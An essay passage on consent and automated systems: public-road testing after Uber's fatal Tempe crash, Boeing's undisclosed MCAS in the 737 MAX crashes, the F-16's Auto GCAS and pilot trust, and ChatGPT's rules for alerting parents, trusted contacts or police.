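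Road tests are useful because pedestrians are there, though a company might say that it is studying only its car and that they merely happen to be nearby. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) describes a Google test car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have included. It concludes that developers have to test on public streets, at some risk to the people in the cars' path. The Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development* quotes the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, who argues that developers will not know how wrong their simulations are unless they test on public roads. This is a good reason to allow the tests, but it also supports the critics' view that pedestrians are part of the experiment.

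Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who thinks that a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries would surely have been halted. Uber halted its tests the day after its car killed the pedestrian, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. Other companies carried on, much as a death in one drug trial does not stop trials of other drugs. But an independent committee reviews a drug trial before it begins, whereas when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash, Arizona still let other companies test as Uber had.

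The obvious reply to the critics is that all drivers impose risks on other people without their consent. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side of North Mill Avenue, and none of their drivers had Herzberg's permission. Learner drivers also practise on public roads, among people who don't know they are involved. Requiring each person's consent would put an end to driving lessons and to driving in general.

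Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for accidents may hold back systems that would make the roads much safer. Such a delay would harm the people those systems would have saved, who have not consented to it either.

These replies show that individual consent is the wrong requirement for road tests, but they don't show that companies need no permission at all. The law makes learner drivers get a permit, drive with a supervisor and pass a test before driving alone. Arizona did not ask Uber to show that its operators stayed alert or that its software could cope with pedestrians. Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at other road users' expense. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators in autumn 2017, which let it run more test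 cars.

American regulations also allow some medical trials on unconscious emergency patients without their consent, provided that researchers consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and results, and submit to independent monitoring. Road tests could meet those conditions. But the trials must also offer patients a possible direct benefit. Herzberg could gain nothing from meeting a test car instead of an ordinary one, so the case for limiting the extra risk to her was stronger than it is for those patients.

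### Hansson's argument against a veto for everyone

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who studies risk, argued in 2006 that informed consent does not work outside its original context of individual patients and research subjects. He gave three reasons why companies and engineers cannot use it with the groups their projects affect.

First, nobody can identify the affected people precisely enough to ask for their consent. Unlike a surgeon, who knows whom she will operate on, Uber could not have listed everyone who would cross its test routes.

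Secondly, consent gives each person a veto. A patient who refuses an operation mainly affects her own treatment, but a pedestrian who refused a road test would stop it for the whole city. On one day in June 2018, Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on about 500 feet of North Mill Avenue. If each had a 99% chance of agreeing to a test, there would be only a 46% chance that all 78 would agree. Including the drivers would reduce that chance to practically zero. A universal veto also favours the status quo, because nobody needs unanimous consent to leave dangerous human drivers on the road.

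Hansson's most important reason is that consent lets people only accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should be able to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. He therefore thinks informed consent does not apply to a company's dealings with groups, though it may still suit dealings with individual customers and employees.

The veto argument is very hard to answer. The argument about identification is weaker, because a company can inform people it cannot identify. The car that killed Herzberg was on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Signs along the road could have told people about the tests, as they do about roadworks, even though nobody could have collected their signed consent.

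Hansson proposes participation instead of consent, which fits the Tempe case well. The choices that mattered most were about how Uber ran its tests, and a vote for or against self-driving cars would not have covered them. Uber could have kept two people in each car, driven at 25 mph, left Volvo's emergency braking on or removed the one-second wait. It made all of these changes after the crash, but residents who knew about the options could have asked for them earlier.

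But participation may not reach the people most at risk. Herzberg had no home address, according to the local fire department, and people in her position seldom attend public meetings about transport. Taking part also doesn't guarantee anyone's safety. If 95% of a town wanted the tests and the other 5% did most of the walking, the majority could outvote the walkers even after a fair discussion. A participatory process therefore needs a limit on the risk it can impose on anyone. It would be reasonable to require that a test car and its operator together protect people outside the car at least as well as the ordinary car it was built from, a standard Uber's car would probably have failed.

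Hansson's exception for employees applies to the operator. Uber paid her and began her training in two-person crews. It could have asked whether she was willing to supervise the car alone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

### Those who choose to ride

If bystanders cannot all have a veto, perhaps the people who choose to use the cars should bear more of the risk. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, bases this view on liability to harm. Someone who has reasonable alternatives but voluntarily does something that foreseeably creates a risk has a weaker claim to protection if that risk leads to harm. Choosing to ride in a self-driving car usually makes a person liable to some degree. When a crash is unavoidable, the car should therefore place more of the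 risk on its users by default, rather than simply minimise harm.

This view is a strong argument against Uber's braking rule. Braking hard poses a small risk to a belted passenger, while failing to brake can kill the pedestrian. Kauppinen's principle favours braking even when the hazard may be a false alarm.

Deciding who counts as having chosen is harder. A blind man with no other way to get to work has fewer reasonable alternatives than someone who could have taken the bus, so he should be less liable, though a car could hardly tell the two apart. Pedestrians also make choices, and by the same reasoning Herzberg may have been partly liable because she could have used a crosswalk 380 feet away. Her share should still be small, since a person with a bicycle creates far less danger on a road than a two-tonne car does. In a test, the company has a larger share than the employee in the driver's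 seat because it chooses the activity and expects to profit from it.

Hübner and White distinguish between people involved and uninvolved in a crash, but their distinction gives Herzberg no special protection. She counts as involved under their first test because the car would hit her if it took no action, and under their second because she had walked into traffic. However, she had entered only ordinary traffic, not a trial of unfinished software.

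Hübner and White draw on an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley threatens five railway workers, who were warned of the danger and receive extra pay for it. The only way to save them is to divert the trolley towards someone having a picnic on a side track, whom the mayor invited there and assured that it was safe. Thomson thinks the picnicker has a stronger claim against the mayor than the workers do, even though there are five of them.

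In Tempe, the operator was like the workers, because Uber had trained and paid her. Herzberg was only partly like the picnicker, because signs prohibited crossing but the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path to the road. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

### What could stand in for consent

Parliaments and governments can authorise a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, as Germany did in its law on crash rules. But Arizona shows that authorisation may offer little protection. The governor had permitted the tests by executive orders in 2015 and 2018, and neither order required companies to apply before testing with an operator inside. The tests were lawful, but no public official had examined the one-second wait or decided it was acceptable.

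Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more demanding. It requires the transport secretary to consult organisations, including ones that represent road users and road safety, before issuing a Statement of Safety Principles, and to lay the statement before Parliament. The principles must be designed so that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make Britain's roads safer overall. The government gathered evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

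The comparison with a careful driver would have been useful in Tempe, where such a driver could have stopped. An overall improvement is less reassuring to pedestrians, because total deaths can fall while pedestrian deaths rise, as in the invented city of riders and walkers. The statement should therefore require that no group of road users ends up worse off.

A law also needs somebody to check the details. Koopman (2022) told a Kansas senate committee, in *Testimony on SB 379 (Opposition)*, that he was the main technical contributor to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The standard calls for a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough. The NTSB noted that the standard is meant for finished systems and was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing them. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*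 proposes adding an "ethics assurance case", in which the company identifies its ethical position and shows that its design follows it. Under this proposal, Uber would have had to write down that it accepted more danger to pedestrians in return for fewer false alarms, and defend this to a reader outside the company.

Such documents achieve little if they are optional. When the NTSB reported, only 16 companies had submitted the voluntary safety reports the federal government encouraged, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended requiring the reports and having the federal road safety agency evaluate them. Companies could also publish more of what they learn from testing, as *Mutual Benefit* advocates. That would give the public something in return for the risk and let outsiders notice a rule like Uber's before it killed someone.

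Regulators can learn from consultation which trade-offs people mind. The British project described by Reed Mobility (2023) aimed to create a process for developers and regulators to ask the public how self-driving vehicles should behave. Such a process works best with concrete questions, such as how many needless emergency stops people would tolerate to spare one pedestrian. An engineer might learn something new from the answers, whereas nearly everyone will say yes if asked whether they want safe cars.

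The closest substitute for consent is a community's power to refuse. In Sweden, a municipality can veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its territory, and the council of Östhammar voted to accept one in 2020. This avoids Hansson's problem, because the elected council holds the veto, not each resident. It also gives the company that wants to build the repository a reason to negotiate.

California's cities have much less power over robotaxis and cannot keep them out. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission issue the permits and collect the companies' reports, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (DDOT, 2026), a survey for the District of Columbia's transport department. In August 2023 the commission approved a large expansion in San Francisco over the objections of city officials, who had complained about cars obstructing fire crews.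 A bill to let cities regulate the services failed the following year. A law that did pass that year has, since July 2026, let police send a company a formal notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule and let emergency officials order the cars out of an area.

There are good reasons not to give every city a full veto. A robotaxi that had to stop at every city limit would be little use in Los Angeles County, which has 88 cities, and a council might refuse the cars to protect taxi drivers' jobs rather than pedestrians. A narrower power over testing would be easier to defend. A city could refuse unfinished systems, or require two operators and a lower speed, while the state decided when a system was safe enough for general use.

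Even a real power to refuse protects only the people who live where it applies. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars in San Francisco because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

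## Two aircraft systems that take control from pilots

Elaine Herzberg knew nothing about Uber's braking rule and had no training to help her respond to it. Pilots are much better placed because they can follow a technical explanation, regulators test their competence, and they practise emergencies in simulators. If disclosure works for anyone, it should work for them. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system that could take control from the pilots, but Boeing left it out of their manuals. The US Air Force installed a different system in its F-16 fighters and briefed the pilots on what it does.

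### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as an update of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward and higher. When the nose is high, the engine housings produce extra lift, which makes it easier for a pilot to pull the nose up too far and stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the controls feel the way certification rules require.

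1. A vane on the side of the plane measured the angle at which the wings met the air. There was a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If that angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes about nine seconds.
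3. The pilot could interrupt this with a thumb switch that moved the stabiliser back.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could start again if the reading was still high.

A vane that failed at a high reading could therefore trigger the same push repeatedly in a plane that was flying normally. Boeing's first design required high g-forces as well as a high vane reading before it acted, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the g-force requirement and roughly quadrupled the movement.

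On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that safeguard, so pulling back, the natural response, no longer had the effect pilots were used to.

### What Boeing left out

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and published its final report in September 2020. The committee found that Boeing had asked the FAA in March 2016 for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, and that the FAA agreed. The officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know how much stronger Boeing had made the system. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials.

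Boeing had a financial reason to say little about MCAS. It was selling the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required simulator training. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training.

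Boeing also made a more respectable argument in November 2018, when one of its vice presidents told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the company tried not to overload crews with unnecessary information. No manual can describe every function of an airliner's software, and the medical standard of material risk would also leave out most of them. But a function that can repeatedly move the tail against the pilot's wishes is material by any reasonable standard.

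In its safety case, Boeing relied on pilots to correct an unwanted MCAS activation quickly. It treated the activation as a kind of "runaway stabiliser", a known fault that pilots are trained to fix from memory by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches. Boeing assumed that they would respond within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. But in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In the final design, MCAS could move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees in ten seconds. The House committee found that Boeing did not share the simulator result with the FAA.

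The NTSB also found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the moving stabiliser without the other alarms that a failed vane would set off. A message that the two vanes disagreed would have helped, but it did not work on about 80% of the planes because the software tied it to an optional display. Boeing learned of this in 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

### The crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia

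On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew took off from Bali in a MAX with a newly fitted vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the two cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, but the captain's written report did not mention the switches. Another crew flew the same plane the next morning. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

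About a week later, Boeing and the FAA each issued a document telling airlines what a failed vane could do and reminding pilots of the cutout switches. Neither document mentioned MCAS, though Boeing described it in a message to airlines a few days later.

On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows that the first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. The switches stopped MCAS but also cut off the electric motor the crew needed to move the stabiliser back. The first officer tried a hand wheel instead but could not make it work. The engines were still at take-off power, and at such a high speed the force of the air on the tail can make the wheel almost impossible to turn. More than two and a half minutes after the first officer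 called for the switches, the crew apparently restored power to the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

### Whether telling the pilots would have been enough

The Boeing vice president told the union he wasn't sure that understanding MCAS would have changed the outcome of the Lion Air crash. The flight from Bali gives some support to his view, because its crew saved the plane without having heard of the system. But they had an extra pilot, and an explanation would surely have helped the next crew as they tried to work out why the nose kept dropping.

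The Ethiopian crash is a better test, because it happened after the warning. The crew chose the remedy they had been reminded of, but they took 35 seconds to choose it, and Boeing had assumed four. Meanwhile, they faced a control column that shook loudly to warn of a stall, and speed and altitude readings that differed between the two sides of the cockpit. These symptoms have their own checklists. A pilot who has every element of capacity in a classroom may have much less of it in a cockpit like that. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce power. Even if that criticism is fair, a safe design has to allow for crews who make such mistakes.

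An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 suggested that a warning would not be enough. The agency estimated as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. It assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

Disclosure might have done more good years earlier, while the system's users, the people best able to criticise the rule, still had time to object. An honest draft manual would have included a sentence like "If one sensor fails, this software may push the nose down every few seconds until you switch off the electric trim." Pilots' unions and airlines would very probably have asked why the software did not check the second sensor.

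When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required that the MCAS rule be changed as well as explained to pilots. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can never push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Every MAX pilot must also train in a full flight simulator, on exercises including an MCAS activation, a runaway stabiliser and the false readings from a failed vane. European regulators cleared the plane in January 2021 and also allowed crews to stop the column shaking when the warning was false.

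### A system whose own purpose comes last

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, protects pilots from flying into the ground, a danger that training cannot remove. Tight turns can drain the blood from a pilot's brain until he passes out, and a pilot in cloud may not realise he is diving. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Earlier systems only gave warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, a disoriented one may respond wrongly, and false alarms make pilots trust warnings less.

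The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces open-source versions for civilian aircraft, explains why the system's purpose ranks last among its requirements. If the software cannot verify its sensor readings of the aircraft's orientation, it does nothing, because a wrong recovery could fly a healthy plane into the ground. MCAS, by contrast, acted on a single reading that it never checked. The second requirement outranks the third because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering.

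Some pilots will die under this ranking, because a pilot who passes out while a sensor is faulty gets no help. The ranking may still save more lives overall. Suppose a cautious system would prevent 98 of 100 crashes and 95% of pilots leave it on, while a system that intervenes more readily would prevent all 100 but only 70% of pilots leave it on. The cautious system then prevents about 93 crashes and the other prevents 70. The 98% is the designers' actual target, measured against past accidents, but the other figures are invented.

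### Waiting until the pilot has almost no time left

*416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes what triggers the system. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the ground built from stored elevation data. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

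To find out how late the system could start a recovery, the developers asked pilots to dive towards the ground in various conditions and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used the results to find the point after which a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between that point and the last moment when a full-strength recovery would still clear the ground.

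For example, an upright aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height every second. Pulling up at 5 g, it needs roughly 140 metres to level off. If pilots would pull up no later than 1.5 seconds before reaching that height, they would do so by about 290 metres. The system would then have to act between 290 and 140 metres, late enough not to annoy pilots who were about to pull up anyway but early enough to prevent a fatal crash.

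*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "recover" over the radio three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of the dive, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. The student told Thuloweit that he woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for "one second", and then started to pull up. Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery by then.

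In two saves, the pilots woke during the recovery and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that their actions alone would have come too late to prevent a crash.

A pilot who is awake can override a recovery while it is happening or turn the system off. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues describe also let him select the level of protection. In the F-22, another fighter, the pilot sets the minimum altitude that the software enforces, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. This is a kind of personal setting, but unlike the owner of a car with an ethical knob, the pilot mostly changes his own risk.

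### How pilots came to trust it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air-safety investigators, describes pilots' initial "fierce resistance" to the system, which had been in development since at least 1983. The developers responded by interviewing and surveying pilots extensively, repeatedly redesigning the system, and adding features that made its behaviour visible.

One of those features is a pair of arrows on the pilot's display that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of automatic recovery. The pilot can see the takeover coming and prevent it by pulling up. The 737 MAX gave its pilots no similar warning that MCAS was about to activate.

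Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure during 103 test flights. If those recoveries are a fair sample, the failure rate is probably below about one in 560. That gave pilots good evidence for relying on a device that acts only when a crash is otherwise nearly certain, though it would be poor evidence for one that acted on every flight.

Lyons and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots first completed an online survey about their attitudes and experiences. Two to four researchers then interviewed them for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for common themes in the transcripts. The pilots cared most that the system did not interfere without cause. They also valued its reliability, the arrows, and the recovery itself, which resembles the one that pilots learn in training. Pilots who have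 flown a manoeuvre hundreds of times understand what they are agreeing to better than they could from any written description.

The study has clear weaknesses, since its fifteen test pilots are a small and unusual group and some of the researchers worked for organisations that had helped to develop or test the system. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study. Such pilots are a better test of disclosure because few have felt the system take over. In an online survey of 142 operational Air Force pilots, only about 12% reported an activation, so most had to rely on briefings, training and other pilots' stories.

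Pilots could easily lose their trust in the system. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, cite a pilot who thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes it will always save him may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help him by showing how close to the ground he can get. A briefing therefore has to cover what the system cannot do, including when it shuts itself off.

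The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, given by the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel's F-16s would soon get it (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Hobbs and Li gave the same figures in 2023, so the count may be out of date. It also depends partly on judgement. In three F-22 incidents, Lockheed Martin recognised one save and the Air Force Safety Center recognised three, one of which involved only a warning that let the pilot recover by himself. But even a cautious count leaves little doubt that the system works, and the US Navy is about to put it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

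### Agreeing in advance to a last resort

Auto GCAS acts faster than anyone could ask a pilot for permission, but he can still give real consent beforehand. He has been told its simple rule: if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and he has not acted, the system will roll it upright and pull up. Hobbs and Li note that the system uses no machine learning, so the rule describes what the software does, not just how it tends to behave. He gives up very little control by agreeing, because the system takes over only when he has almost no time left to act. Nobody has to guess whether he would want it to step in, since almost all pilots want to avoid hitting the ground.

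MCAS took control from pilots who were awake and whose plane was in no danger until the software acted. Even with a full briefing, they would have had to accept a system that could overrule them based on bad data while they still had time to fly the plane themselves.

Acting late does not by itself make a rule acceptable, though. Uber's test car also delayed its braking, but the people inside got the smoother ride while the pedestrian bore the risk. An F-16 pilot experiences both the nuisance of an early recovery and the danger of a late one, so he is well placed to say how the designers should balance them, though he could not make that choice for someone in another aircraft.

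The pilots' consent also has limits, because the Air Force selects, trains and commands them. Thuloweit reports that pilots in the student's squadron must check that Auto GCAS is on before take-off, and a junior officer may not feel free to skip an item on a checklist. The Air Force also has a financial reason to want the system on. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that every dollar spent on it preserves $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force's interests and the pilot's largely coincide here, because the same manoeuvre saves both the pilot and the plane.

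The rule would also be harder to explain to civilian pilots. Small planes and airliners cannot climb as steeply as a fighter, so the FAA VAIL Project's version for these aircraft chooses between at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. A private pilot who flies twice a month would have to understand a more complicated rule with much less training than a fighter pilot. The safety of any passengers would depend on whether the pilot had understood the rule and left the system switched on.

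Airline passengers did not consent to MCAS, though they made up nearly all of the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes. They could not have judged the system even if Boeing had described it to them. They relied on pilots and regulators to do that, and Boeing had withheld information that both needed. When American Airlines put the MAX back into service in December 2020, it let customers who did not want to fly on it change to another flight.

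## Chatbots that alert others when a user seems to be in danger

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than a billion users a week, and a decision rule determines when the company breaks a user's confidence by alerting a parent, a friend or the police. Someone who tells a chatbot that he is thinking of killing himself or somebody else may badly want nobody to find out, whereas an F-16 pilot who passes out in a dive almost certainly wants the plane's software to take over.

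OpenAI usually has time to ask a user for permission before alerting someone, since worrying conversations can go on for weeks. But a user planning a murder would refuse, and the question might prompt him to act sooner. Another person's life is also at stake, so he shouldn't be the only one to decide whether his plan stays secret. If a user endangers only himself, alerting someone against his will is the kind of paternalism that Millar objects to in medicine.

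### Whom OpenAI may tell

In August 2025, OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that its staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and might refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published that September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a different rule for suicidal users under 18. The company would try to contact their parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. OpenAI introduced parental controls two weeks later and a "trusted contact" feature for adults in May 2026.

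| Who may hear | What triggers the alert | Human review first | How the user can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linked parent | Serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating | Yes | Not linking accounts, or unlinking them |
| A linked parent | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence | Process may differ | The same |
| An adult's trusted contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern | Yes | Not naming anyone, or removing the contact |
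| The police | Imminent and credible risk to other people | Yes | Not confiding in ChatGPT |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process before a police referral. Automated tools scan conversations for signs of danger. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Parents and trusted contacts learn the general reason for an alert but do not get a transcript. A suicidal adult who has named no trusted contact is directed to helplines. The April 2026 rules provide for police referrals only when other people are at risk.

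### The lower threshold after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its software flagged the conversations and staff reviewed them. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees wanted the company's leaders to tell the police. The leaders did not, because they saw no credible and imminent plan.

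O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police. She dated the work on the new criteria only to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the criteria took effect. Anyone who read the August 2025 statement and kept confiding in ChatGPT had therefore accepted a narrower rule than the one OpenAI later applied.

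OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. By comparison, governments asked it for the content of users' data 146 times in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

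Even a single case can be hard to judge. In June, Brazilian police arrested a farmer who had spent nearly two months telling ChatGPT about wanting to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil. Police thought he meant to kill the boy by the day after the arrest, and they found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances at his home, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026). His lawyer says he was only talking nonsense. He spent 54 days in custody, and by late September nobody had charged him. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or the man may have spent those 54 days in custody over something he would never have done.

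Very small error rates matter at this scale. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of a billion users over three months, staff would have 100,000 harmless people to review. If staff then wrongly referred one in 1,000 of those to the police, that would be 100 people, about half the number of referrals OpenAI reported. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. These reports should include how many referrals turned out to be false alarms.

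### What therapists tell their patients

Therapists face the same conflict. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start of therapy, unless that is not feasible or would be harmful, and again if circumstances change. Patients therefore usually know before they confide anything that the therapist might disclose a serious threat.

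The best-known legal case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom he did not name but who was easy to identify. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists who determine, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps.

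The ruling supports breaking a confidence to protect a third party, but the case shows that telling the police may not be enough. OpenAI's published rules do not provide for warning the person in danger. The company also knows less than a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask him what he meant. Its reviewers have only text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. This is a reason for OpenAI to require stronger evidence than a therapist would before going to the police, although the flexible criteria adopted around the time of Tumbler Ridge allow it to act on weaker evidence.

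OpenAI's promises to Canada are voluntary. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, argues that Canada needs enforceable legal duties. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the privacy advocate Sharon Polsky has the opposite worry and asks how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". The Tarasoff ruling already requires therapists, to some extent, to protect people their patients threaten, but therapists tell patients about this beforehand. Altman wants the law to protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers. If OpenAI wants that privilege, it should also accept a duty to explain the exceptions to users at the start.

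### Whether the terms tell users enough

OpenAI's privacy policy has long reserved a right to share personal data to protect the safety of users or the public. Such a clause may make an alert lawful, but it gives users little idea that a stranger may read their messages and call the police. A reasonable person would need to know about that possibility before deciding whether to confide in a chatbot.

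The August 2025 statement was more specific, but it was in the middle of a long blog post, and Noor Al-Sibai described readers' anger at finding it there. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether OpenAI scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers, and whether it would contact the police where the user lived or where the company was based. The Brazilian farmer's case partly answers the second question, though he presumably did not know the answer before officers arrived.

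Before the first conversation, ChatGPT could tell users, "If you seem about to hurt someone, our staff may read this chat and tell the police," and repeat the message when the rule changes. OpenAI already does something similar for adults with a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, before any reviewer reads the conversation, the company tells the user that it may notify the contact. It would be unwise to give someone planning an attack a warning at that point, but a general notice at the start would give him no more warning than a therapist's patient gets.

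### Teenagers and people in crisis

ChatGPT is open to people aged 13 and over. Many teenagers can understand that ChatGPT may alert a parent, but may not appreciate that this could happen to them. Teenagers must agree to be linked to a parent's account, and according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either side can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent is told. This gives teenagers more say than medicine often does, though a parent who pays for the phone can make it difficult to refuse.

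The alert could also go to an abusive parent. A girl whose father hits her might be in more danger if he learned that she had talked about suicide. She can link to only one parent or guardian, and the trusted contact feature is for adults, so she cannot name an aunt or a teacher. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for teenagers to choose an emergency contact with their parents' oversight. That would help many of them, but teenagers should not need the approval of a parent they fear.

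Teenagers also need to know about the rule. The teen version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, has five introductory pop-up messages. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes the wellbeing message, which promises "extra care with sensitive topics" and reminders to take a break but does not mention alerts to parents.

Parents may rely on alerts that never arrive. The Institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and none produced an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The test accounts didn't belong to real teenagers, and OpenAI warns that alerts may not work for a few hours after linking. Even so, a parent who agreed to link accounts because she expected to hear about an explicit suicidal message has been misled about what the system does.

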